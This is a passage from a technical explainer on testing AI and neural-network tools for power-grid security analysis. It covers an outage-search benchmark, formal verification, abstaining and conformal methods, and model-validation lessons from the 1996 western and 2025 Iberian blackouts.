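| Mix of three simple rankings | 22% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% | 83% |

Under the 80-check limit, the best method was a simple rule that ranked pairs by how heavily loaded their branches were before the outage. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, found six of the 20 worst pairs on average, but its results varied widely between operating conditions. Qwen3.5 scored the same as one of the ranking tools because it only checked that tool's top candidates. Command-R-35B checked 13 percent of the worst pairs but submitted a list in only one of the eight cases, so an operator would have received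 nothing in the other seven.

Counting how many of the 20 worst pairs each search method found exaggerates some of the differences between methods. The average severity of those 20 pairs was 93 percent of the maximum, so a pair that just missed the list may have been almost as dangerous. Random choice found only 8 percent of the 20 worst pairs, but the worst pair it checked was typically 93 percent as severe as the true worst.

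The benchmark is also much simpler than real security analysis. Its DC model, a linear approximation of power flow, leaves out voltage and reactive power. The benchmark measures severity by overloads plus a penalty for splitting the grid, and it does not simulate cascades. The limit of 80 checks is artificial, since a computer can check all 1,035 pairs in seconds. Mylonas and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a ranking of models. The benchmark shows how to evaluate an agent's search on a grid small enough that the full answer is known.

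### Testing a tool on the cases found

To test a decision-support tool on these cases, developers give it only the data it would have in the control room. A warning tool should flag the dangerous combination. If the tool recommends an action, developers simulate the action and check whether it prevents the overload or blackout. They should also include harmless combinations to count false alarms.

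The search deliberately chose unusual cases, so a tool's failure rate in such a test differs from its failure rate in service. Importance sampling can correct for this if the analyst keeps the weights. In the example with lines A and B, about 75 of the 300 runs end in a blackout. If a tool fails to warn of 15 of them, its detection rate is 80 percent, and the probability of a blackout without a warning in a given hour is (15/300) × 0.00004, or 2 in a million. Cases from a worst-case search have no such weights, so they can reveal a weakness but can't be used to estimate how often it would matter.

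Developers can also search directly for cases in which the simulated damage is high but the tool predicts that it will be low. This finds blind spots more efficiently than searching for the greatest damage, and is similar to training an opponent against a particular control agent. Even if the search finds no errors, only a mathematical proof can rule them out over a whole range of inputs.

### When a learned model chooses the test cases

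Physical simulation is slow, so developers may use a learned model to choose which cases to simulate. If they then use those cases to test another learned model, the test is partly circular, because both models may misjudge the same cases.

Mai and colleagues trained a neural network on the intact grid and on single outages, then used it to score random combinations of several outages. They simulated the highest-scoring combinations and used them to train a second model, which generates new combinations for the current state of the grid. A full AC power-flow calculation then checks each generated combination.

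The generator was good at finding severe cases. On a 118-bus grid, the 50 most severe of its 200 cases had an average severity of about 430, compared with 250 for random combinations. Severity combines the largest change in flow on any line with the largest voltage deviation, not the number of customers cut off. The comparison leaves out the roughly 13 percent of generated cases in which the power-flow calculation did not converge, although some of these may represent a collapsing grid.

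The weak point is the network used to select the generator's training cases. Suppose two parallel lines supply a city and either can carry the full load alone, so the city blacks out only if both fail. A network trained only on single outages has no example of this interaction and may give the pair a low score. The pair would then be left out of the generator's training data, and the generator might never produce it. A warning tool trained on the same single outages could also miss the pair and still pass the test, because the test would not include it. The power-flow check cannot restore missed combinations because it only removes harmless cases from the list.

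Mai and colleagues give a rule for how many generated cases to check. If a share *q* of them are severe, the probability that *B* checks find none is (1 − q)^B. With *q* at 5 percent, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one severe case. The rule is sound, but it doesn't estimate how many other severe cases remain. Under a separate theorem in the paper, if the generator closely matches the true distribution of cases, nearly all of its draws will be severe once it has made enough of them. This cannot be right as printed, because if 5 percent of all combinations were severe, a generator that matched the true distribution exactly would produce about 5 percent severe cases however many it drew.

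Developers can reduce the circularity by choosing test cases with several unrelated methods, such as a loading rule, an optimization and storm reconstructions. They can also measure what a search misses. On a small grid, they can compare its results with a check of every pair or triple, and on a large one, they can simulate a random sample of the cases it did not select. If none of 3,000 randomly sampled pairs is severe, the rule of three implies with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the unselected pairs are severe. In a grid with 50 million pairs, the search could still have missed 50,000 severe ones.

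## Neural networks that judge grid security: proofs and refusals to answer

Researchers have applied mathematical proofs to neural networks to cover the inputs that a search misses. These networks replace two slow grid calculations, the N-1 check and optimal power flow. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within every limit. Other researchers expect a tool to face conditions that no proof covers, so they design it to give no answer in unfamiliar cases.

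### The worst case of a two-unit network

Consider a grid with two power plants. Plant A is cheap and can produce up to 80 megawatts, and plant B is expensive and can produce up to 20. Demand, *d*, varies between 60 and 100 megawatts. The cheapest dispatch uses A alone up to 80 megawatts and B for the rest. Suppose that training produces this network for A's output, with B supplying whatever remains:

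A = max(0, d) − 1.2 × max(0, d − 84)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, as in the earlier heating-demand example. A developer who tests the network at demands of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 megawatts gets outputs of 60, 70, 80, 82.8 and 80.8. The average violation of A's limit is 0.72 megawatts, and the largest is 2.8.

To find the worst violation at any demand in the range, the developer passes the network's equations to an optimization solver. The solver needs linear constraints, so the developer replaces the ReLU with four inequalities and a binary variable *r*, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. The second unit has input x = d − 84, which lies between −24 and 16, and output *z*:

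- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x
- z ≤ 16r
- z ≤ x + 24(1 − r)

When *r* is 0, the first and third inequalities force *z* to be 0, and the second then requires the input *x* to be 0 or less. When *r* is 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *x*. The inequalities therefore reproduce the unit exactly. Demand never falls below 60, so the other unit is always on and needs no binary variable.

The solver now maximizes A − 80. When *r* is 0, demand is at most 84 and A equals demand, so the violation is at most 4 megawatts. When *r* is 1, demand is at least 84 and A equals 100.8 − 0.2d, which falls as demand rises, so the violation is again at most 4. The largest violation is therefore 4 megawatts, at a demand of 84, which the five tests missed. The same method proves that B never produces more than 19.2 megawatts, which is within its limit.

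### Test averages and proven worst cases

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced this approach to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They trained a network to classify states of a 9-bus test grid as safe or unsafe under the N-1 rule. The network classified 98.3 percent of 1,500 test states correctly, but 11 of the 322 states it classified as safe were unsafe.

For any given state, the solver finds the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the classification. Operators could then learn, for example, that the network will classify as safe every state in which one generator produces 50 to 100 megawatts and another produces 30 to 80. This guarantee covers only the network's classification, so a conventional calculation still has to establish that those states are actually safe.

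Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, maximized constraint violations, as in the two-plant example, for networks that predict the cheapest dispatch. They used the DC model, which leaves out voltage, and trained five networks of 150 units for each of seven test grids. These are their average results for violations of generator limits:

| Buses | Maximum demand (MW) | Average violation in testing (MW) | Largest violation in the data (MW) | Proven worst case (MW) |
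|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 283 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the proven worst-case violation was about 120 times the test average and nearly seven times the largest violation in 100,000 training and test samples. For line limits on the same grid, the proven worst case was 33 times the largest violation in the data. For the 57-bus grid, the team proved that no demand pattern in the range would make the networks overload a line.

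The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, which random samples rarely reach. Venzke and colleagues varied each load independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads were equal in size, total demand in nearly all of the 100,000 samples would fall between 75 and 85 percent of the maximum, because high loads in some places would offset low ones in others. A cold night, however, raises all the loads together. On three grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end cut the worst violations by more than 80 percent. Developers can therefore improve the guarantee by training a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use.

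### Scaling up to larger grids

Each unit that can switch on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 150 such units have about 10⁴⁵. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them. Venzke and colleagues needed about five minutes per network on a laptop. They saved time by holding constant every unit that was on in all the samples or off in all of them, which removed 56 percent of the binary variables. This shortcut weakens the proof because a unit that is on at every sampled point may still switch off somewhere between them, and the solver would not search there.

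The full AC equations, which include voltage, multiply variables together and often make the exact problem intractable. Newer verifiers therefore replace each unit with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the two-plant example, *z* is never less than zero. This fact alone shows that A is at most *d*, and so that the violation is at most 20 megawatts. That bound is valid but five times the exact answer of 4 megawatts. *z* is also never less than (5/6)(*d* − 84). This line shows that A is at most 84, which gives the exact answer. Verifiers adjust the slopes of such lines to tighten the bound. If it is still too loose, they split the problem at the point where a unit switches and bound each part separately.

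Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used this method on grids of up to 793 buses. They also added the bound to the training loss, so that the network learned to keep its worst case small. (In 2021, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, had reduced proven worst cases in the simpler DC problem by adding physical equations to the training.) The table gives voltage violations as multiples of normal voltage, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus:

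| Buses | Ordinary training: largest in testing | Ordinary training: proven bound | Worst-case training: largest in testing | Worst-case training: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The bound of 53 times normal voltage is so high mostly because the method can produce loose bounds. The verifier could run for only 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid, and some bounds would probably tighten with more time. For the 793-bus network with worst-case training, the true worst case is between 0.05, which occurred in testing, and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 0.35 may be too high for operational use. Their best result was on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the network with worst-case training would never overload a line.

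The 793-bus network was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver, but worst-case training reduced the average match between the power each load needed and the power it received in the predicted state from 89.5 to 84.9 percent. A second design predicted only the generator settings and then ran a conventional power-flow calculation, which balanced every load exactly. This design was only 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver, and the team could not verify its line flows because the verifier cannot trace bounds through a calculation that repeats until it converges.

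Verifiers can contain bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for a wrong one. One set of problems had known answers, to expose faulty verifiers. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its calculations, so a result very close to a limit could change in use. The contest's power-grid benchmark covers small changes around demand patterns with a known workable dispatch, which is a much narrower guarantee than one for every demand between 60 and 100 percent.

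### What the proofs leave out

Both dispatch studies cap the range at each load's nominal maximum. Venzke and colleagues did not go higher because often no dispatch can then meet all demand within the grid's limits, and operators would have to shed load. In the two-plant example, a demand of 110 megawatts exceeds the plants' combined capacity of 100. The network still outputs 78.8 megawatts from A and 31.2 from B, although B can produce only 20. The right response is to shed 10 megawatts of load, but the network has no output for that.

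The proofs also treat each plant's maximum output as fixed. A proof that assumed all of PJM's plants were available would not have applied during Winter Storm Elliott, even if demand had stayed within the range the proof covered.

A change in the grid's layout also invalidates the proof, because power takes different paths once a line is out. The 118-bus grid has 17,205 pairs of line outages. Separate proofs for all the pairs, at five minutes each, would take about two months on one laptop, and developers might first have to train a network for each layout.

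Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) offer a partial solution in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*. Removing a line affects the rest of the grid the same way as leaving it in place and adjusting the power that enters the grid at its two ends. The right adjustment depends on the voltages after the outage, which are unknown at first. The method starts with a guess at these voltages, calculates the adjustment, and gives it to a neural network trained only on the intact grid. It then repeats the calculation with the voltages the network predicts.

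The team proved that this process settles on a single answer if the voltages stay within a set range and each repetition shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. On the 118-bus grid, these conditions held for all the single-line outages tested. The proof does not cover the answer's accuracy, which the team checked with numerical tests. The method excludes lines whose loss would split the grid. It also covers only one outage at a time, but an ice storm can bring down many lines.

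Finally, a proof covers only the physical effects included in its equations. A proof based on the DC model cannot rule out a voltage collapse. The AC power-flow equations include voltage but describe a steady state, so a proof based on them cannot show whether generators would fall out of step in the seconds after a short circuit.

### A tool that answers only from matching cases

Cerar, Sodin and colleagues tested a tool for this last problem in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026). During a short circuit, generators speed up at different rates, and they lose synchronism if protective equipment takes too long to disconnect the fault. The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last without this happening. Engineers normally find it by simulating the same fault with different durations, and they must repeat this for every fault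 location.

The tool instead searches an archive of grid states that engineers have already simulated. It considers only states with exactly the same lines in service as the current one, according to 907 on/off indicators. It then averages their clearing times for faults at the same location, giving more weight to states with similar voltages and power flows. If the archive has no match, the tool abstains, and the case goes to a full simulation.

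The team used data from the Slovenian transmission operator ELES for 4,393 states between June 2024 and January 2025, with 322,823 simulated faults. They compared it with a synthetic 39-bus grid on which no line was ever switched:

| Archive available to the tool | Share of faults answered |
|---|---|
| Synthetic grid, all other states | 99.9996% |
| ELES, all other states, including later ones | 73.47% |
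| ELES, earlier states only | 56.34% |

In practice, operators could get only the last of these rates, and only if they continuously added new simulations to the archive. When the team froze the archive at various dates, less than 3 percent of later states had any match.

The tool's accuracy depended much less on which states were available. For the faults it could answer using only earlier states, its average error was 0.053 seconds, compared with 0.048 seconds when it could also use later ones. Half the errors were no more than about 0.01 seconds. However, in a related test, one error in 20 was at least 0.23 seconds, more than the 0.2-second threshold below which the team counted a state as unsafe.

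The archive was the main limit because 1,049 of the 1,785 line configurations in the ELES data occurred only once. Each of the others typically appeared within a single period of about three hours and rarely returned, so many of the tool's good matches were states from a few hours earlier. When the team excluded all states within three hours of each case, the average error rose by 77 percent.

The matching rule caused much of the problem. All the line switching in the data took place in neighbouring grids, so a line opened abroad could leave a Slovenian state without a match. In three samples of 300 states, dropping the rule reduced the average error but increased the largest error by 4.5 to 22 percent. A utility that plans for emergencies may reasonably accept more abstentions to avoid the largest errors, although a few maximum values are weak evidence about the tail of the error distribution.

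The tool also fails to recognise some unfamiliar states. It has no limit on how far demand or voltage may be from the nearest archived case, so it would still answer at record demand if the line configuration matched. The tool could abstain when the nearest case is too distant, and Cerar and colleagues tested whether this distance identified poor estimates. Distance was the best of seven indicators on the ELES data, but on the synthetic grid, discarding the estimates with the most distant matches was worse than discarding estimates at random. Developers therefore need to test such an indicator on the grid where operators will use it.

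### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range to each estimate and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Cerar and colleagues suggest it as a next step for their tool. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the usual version:

1. Set aside *n* past cases that the model did not train on, and calculate the size of its error on each.
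2. Choose an acceptable failure rate, α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the range.

With 99 past cases and a failure rate of 10 percent, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.06 seconds. If the tool then predicts a clearing time of 0.25 seconds, the range is 0.19 to 0.31 seconds. Part of that range is below the 0.2-second threshold, so the tool should send the case to a full simulation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the equivalent for a classifier, which abstains unless it can narrow the possible labels to exactly one.

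The guarantee, provided that no two errors are equal, is

1 − α ≤ P(true value is in the range) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide.

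The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same if their order changes. A storm unlike any past case breaks this condition, because its error will probably be among the largest.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that such a change reduces the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. If ρ is 5 percent, a 90 percent guarantee becomes 85 percent. If the new conditions are nights colder than any in the old data, such cold had a probability of zero under the old conditions and has a probability of 1 under the new ones, so ρ is 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees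 any coverage.

Coverage can also be poor for storms that resemble past ones. The guarantee, like the calibration of weather forecasts, is an average over all cases, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold within a subgroup. Developers could calibrate on storms alone, but they have very few. If they used the seven major heat and cold events that FERC counted, the method would need the eighth smallest error to set a 90 percent range. There would be only seven errors, so it could only return an unlimited range.

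### A threshold that failed, and random audits

In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) measured how badly a guarantee of this kind can fail on a grid. Operators often use a fast linear formula to score possible line outages and run the full AC calculation only for those that look dangerous. Manoharan used past data to set the cut-off score so that no more than 15 percent of the skipped outages would overload a line, and then increased demand.

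The limit held on a 300-bus grid, but on grids with 118 and 1,354 buses, 50 to 86 percent of the skipped outages caused an overload. When the largest grid was under stress, the formula predicted no overload for 97 percent of the outages that caused one. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in could not bring the rate much below 50 percent, because the dangerous outages had the same scores as the safe ones.

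Manoharan's remedy is to audit the formula continually. In each control period, the tool picks some outages at random, runs the full calculation on them, and uses the results to set a new cut-off. Suppose it audits 19 of the outages below a possible cut-off and finds no overload. By the formula for a perfect record, the overload rate is then at most 14.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the tool can skip the others. With 18 audits, the upper bound would be 15.3 percent, which is too high, and the tool would have to run the full calculation on more outages.

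The audited outages come from the grid's current state, so the guarantee does not depend on past conditions. If the formula is poor, the tool runs more full calculations, but the guarantee still holds. In tests on the three grids, the method stayed within its limit and avoided 29 to 75 percent of the full calculations.

A 15 percent limit is far looser than the N-1 rule, which allows no overloads, and Manoharan does not propose the method for cases where policy requires checking every outage. A 1 percent limit would require about 300 clean audits, more than the number of lines in the 118-bus grid, so the tool would save nothing there unless it combined several control periods. The guarantee also covers only overloaded lines and holds only if the AC model is correct.

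### Preparing for cases without an answer

When a tool abstains, someone has to run the conventional calculation, and this work is likely to peak when the grid is in an unusual state. Suppose operators check 100 possible faults every 15 minutes, and their computer needs 30 seconds to simulate each one. If the tool answers 75 of them, simulating the other 25 takes 12.5 minutes. If a storm changes the grid's layout and the tool answers only 10, simulating the remaining 90 takes 45 minutes, and the results arrive too late. To be safe, the utility needs four computers, enough to simulate all 100 faults within 15 minutes without the tool.

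The ELES results suggest that this extra work could be large even without a storm. With a 0.2-second threshold, the tool sent 81 percent of states to full simulation because it either predicted a short clearing time or had no answer for at least one fault. It still missed about 2.5 percent of the unsafe states. By the same threshold, 62 percent of states were unsafe, so even a perfect tool would have sent most states to simulation.

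Utilities can reduce abstentions by simulating more grid states in advance. Cerar and colleagues suggest using gaps in the archive to decide which states to simulate next. Before an ice storm, for example, engineers could simulate the layouts that would result from losing the most exposed lines. They could not cover every combination of lines but could start with lines that share towers or a route.

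Operators also need a rule for cases that neither the tool nor the simulation resolves in time. The cautious choice is to treat them as unsafe and reduce the flows on the affected lines. This costs some money on an ordinary day, but during a shortage it could force operators to shed load that the grid could have served.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system should get more authority only if each warning signal has a planned response and a named person responsible for it. Their argument is conceptual rather than based on grid trials, but the rule is easy to apply here. A utility would specify in advance which calculation starts when the tool abstains, who receives the result, and what operators do if it does not arrive.

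The conventional simulation can also fail in unusual conditions. Of the 5,136 states that engineers tried to simulate for the ELES archive, 707 ended in errors. Some of the power-flow calculations did not converge, and some states had line configurations that the software was not designed to handle. The archive may therefore lack some of the unusual states for which operators would most need a match.

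## How far grid simulations can be trusted: the blackouts of 1996 and 2025

Real emergencies are so rare that developers train and test most tools on simulated ones. They train agents in Grid2Op, failure searches rank outages by simulated damage, and proofs about neural networks assume the grid equations are correct. If a simulator misrepresents the grid under stress, a tool trained in it learns the same mistake, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal it. The blackouts of 1996 and 2025 show how such errors arise and how hard they are to find in advance.

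### The western blackout of 10 August 1996

On 10 August 1996, generators in the north of the western North American grid began to swing against those in the south. The grid broke into four islands and customers lost 31 gigawatts of supply, according to NASPI (2026), a forum for engineers who work with synchronised grid measurements. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the blackout affected more than seven million people.

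Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's high-voltage network, then tried to reproduce the event by simulating the sequence of failures with the region's standard model (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999, *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*). In the recordings from the real grid the swings grew, but in the model they died away and the grid remained stable.

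A fairly small error can produce this difference. If ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly an oscillation fades, the size of the oscillation after *n* swings is roughly

initial size × e^(−2πζn)

An oscillation that swings once every four seconds with a damping ratio of 2 percent shrinks to 15 percent of its initial size within a minute. If the ratio is −2 percent, it grows to 6.6 times its initial size. A simulation that overestimates the damping ratio by four percentage points can therefore make an oscillation that would cause a blackout look harmless.

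NASPI lists four parts of the model that engineers improved to get a close match:

- The Pacific DC Intertie is a direct-current link between the Northwest and Southern California. Its controls affect the power it carries when the voltage at its ends changes.
- Automatic generation control is a central system that adjusts power plants every few seconds to correct the frequency and the exchanges between areas.
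- Governors raise a turbine's output when the frequency falls. Some steam plants had blocked theirs, so other plants had to make up the lost power, which changed the flows on the lines.
- Electric motors keep drawing nearly the same power when voltage drops, which puts more strain on a weak grid than a simple model of demand implies.

Kosterev and colleagues had to make several such changes before the simulation approximated the recordings. A match reached this way is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because different sets of corrections can produce the same curve. Suppose a grid's damping ratio would be 8 percent without the effects of blocked governors and motors. Blocked governors reduce it by 3 percentage points and motors by 7, which leaves −2 percent. A model that subtracts 7 points for governors and 3 for motors also gives −2 percent and fits the recording just as well. The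 utilities then unblock the governors, and a hot summer adds 20 percent more motors, mostly in air conditioners. The true damping ratio is now 8 − 8.4, or −0.4 percent, so the grid is still unstable. The model gives 8 − 3.6, or 4.4 percent, and wrongly predicts that the grid is stable by a comfortable margin.

More measurements would help distinguish the two models, but the western grid had no synchronised wide-area monitoring in 1996. According to NASPI, engineers therefore lacked detailed information on how each part of the grid had swung.

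After the blackout, the regional reliability council required performance tests of western power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models. These tests can detect a blocked governor, but they don't measure the motors in customers' homes and factories. NERC cites an August 2000 oscillation in the same grid as another example of why models need validation.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

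Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny day. A 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes in its final report, which ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

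Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so they raise the voltage.

Two oscillations crossed the Iberian grid in the half hour before the 2025 collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) estimates that the damping ratio was close to zero while they lasted. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026) names overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause. A study that simulated only oscillations or only voltage stability would have missed these interactions.

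The final sequence, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's briefing describe it, was:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
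| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they produced less, they also absorbed less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, illustrate the effect. For a plant with power factor pf (the ratio of active power to total power), the reactive power *Q* that accompanies an output *P* is

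Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

At a power factor of 0.98, the reactive power a plant absorbs is about 20 percent of its output, so reducing output by 500 megawatts removes about 100 megavars of absorption. The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165 megavars. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which tripped more plants.

The voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, within the normal European range of 380 to 420. But plants often connect at a lower voltage through a transformer, and EPRI found that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side had caused overvoltage on the 220-kilovolt side. A simulator that checks only the 400-kilovolt grid against its limits would therefore have shown no reason for plants to trip. Some protective relays were also set below the required thresholds, and others acted without the delay that would have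 let a brief spike pass.

Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have absorbed more, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch them by hand and did not have time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant mainly for shortages of generation. EPRI warns that cutting off demand can make overvoltage worse.

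Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish transmission operator, emphasises that all prior studies had found the grid within its security criteria. Those criteria follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single element, and the company counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. EPRI's review, which two Spanish power companies paid for, describes a grid under visible strain, with voltages in the emergency range that morning and more than a hundred manual switching actions. It also notes that the published reports do not document which decision tools the control room had or how they performed. The 2025 blackout therefore provides evidence about simulators and operating rules, but it does not show how an AI tool would have performed.

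### Missing records and rival simulations

Investigators could not reconstruct every step of the 2025 Iberian blackout. The panel could not find out why some plants had disconnected before the blackout because they had no fault recordings, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). Some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order, and grid operators could not fully observe some parts of the system. The panel had to estimate some losses and warned that its list of trips might be incomplete. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that several Spanish distribution and generating companies had been slow to provide high-quality data, while investigators had obtained data from Portugal and France without such delays.

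The behavior of rooftop solar was especially hard to reconstruct. Demand on the transmission grid rose by about 317 megawatts in the last minute before the large trips, partly because small solar systems were switching off. Operators could not monitor or control most of these systems, so the panel relied on data from inverter manufacturers. A simulator that treats that demand as ordinary consumption can match the total on a normal day and still fail to reproduce what happens when the voltage rises.

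Even the official classification of the event could mislead a developer who uses it to train a warning tool. The European incident scale counts a high voltage of this kind as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage stayed more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the extract in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). The training labels would therefore show no voltage violation in Spain that day.

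According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but that more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating machines provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica had run its own simulation in 2025, in which conventional plants controlled voltage as the rules required. In that simulation, Spain lost only the plants that had tripped incorrectly, and the grid survived. The company says that panel members from outside Red Eléctrica reached a consistent result in their own simulations.

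This agreement is useful evidence, although Red Eléctrica has an interest in a result that places responsibility on power plants. A simulator should reproduce the real collapse before anyone relies on its simulations of how events could have gone differently. Neither Red Eléctrica's statement nor Power Magazine's account gives the difference between simulated and recorded voltages. Simulations can also agree because they share incomplete data. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, separately analysed the blackout with its own models. It called its conclusions preliminary and said that a fuller study would need information that only Red Eléctrica held.

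Several of the panel's recommendations, all of which are voluntary, would make the next reconstruction easier. Grid operators would save a common model of the grid immediately after a major event, share data under a permanent agreement, and be ready to provide standardised records within 24 hours. They would also investigate unexpected trips during normal operation. Such investigations could have been useful in Spain, where EPRI reports that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected plants and customers before the blackout. Other recommendations address the causes directly, for example by calling for automatic control of shunt reactors, correct relay settings, and renewable plants that respond to voltage.

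### Replaying a disturbance

Engineers check a simulator by replaying a real disturbance. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a suitable event, such as the sudden loss of a large power plant, and set up the model to match the power flows, demand and generation just before it. They then simulate the event and compare the result with measurements. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second with synchronised clocks, make this comparison much more detailed than was possible in 1996.

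A simulated curve can nearly match the real one during the first swing even if one oscillation is growing and the other is fading. In the damping example above, the real oscillation is 13 percent larger after one swing and the simulated one is 12 percent smaller, but after a minute the real one is more than 40 times as large as the simulated one. Engineers should therefore compare the frequency and damping of the oscillations as well as the average error.

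A model that passes validation can later become inaccurate. Allen and Kosterev warn of "drift" as new kinds of generators and demand appear and small discrepancies accumulate. NERC's standard MOD-033 is meant to ensure that models are checked regularly. FERC approved its latest revision, MOD-033-3, in 2026. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) defines model validation as comparing simulation results with measurements to see how closely they match. Verification means checking the model's structure and settings against the equipment's documentation.

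MOD-033-3 requires each planning coordinator, the organisation responsible for planning a region's grid, to compare its model with measurements at least once every 24 months. It must check both steady power flows and the response to a local disturbance. Grid operators must supply the measurements. The revised standard also covers inverter-based resources, such as solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which can change their output almost instantly when voltage or frequency changes. Some disconnect when they are most needed. FERC's description of the standard gives no numerical limit for the mismatch between model and measurements.

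A companion standard, MOD-026-2, covers models of individual plants and other equipment. It requires owners of inverter-based plants to provide detailed models of their fast electrical behaviour, but exempts older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Six grid operators, including PJM and MISO, objected that they could not assess reliability accurately without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to build them, and that this could endanger the grid. FERC kept the exemption. Planners can use generic models instead, but these may not include an unusual relay setting at a particular plant.

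### Why a match on ordinary days is not enough

FERC counts 62 planning coordinators, so the minimum under MOD-033-3 is about 31 dynamic comparisons a year across the country. Most will probably involve ordinary disturbances, since severe ones are rare. An ordinary disturbance tests only the equipment that responds to it, so the recording won't capture the effect of a relay that didn't operate or a limit on voltage support that a generator didn't reach. In 1996, low voltage and generators at their limits made the oscillations worse.

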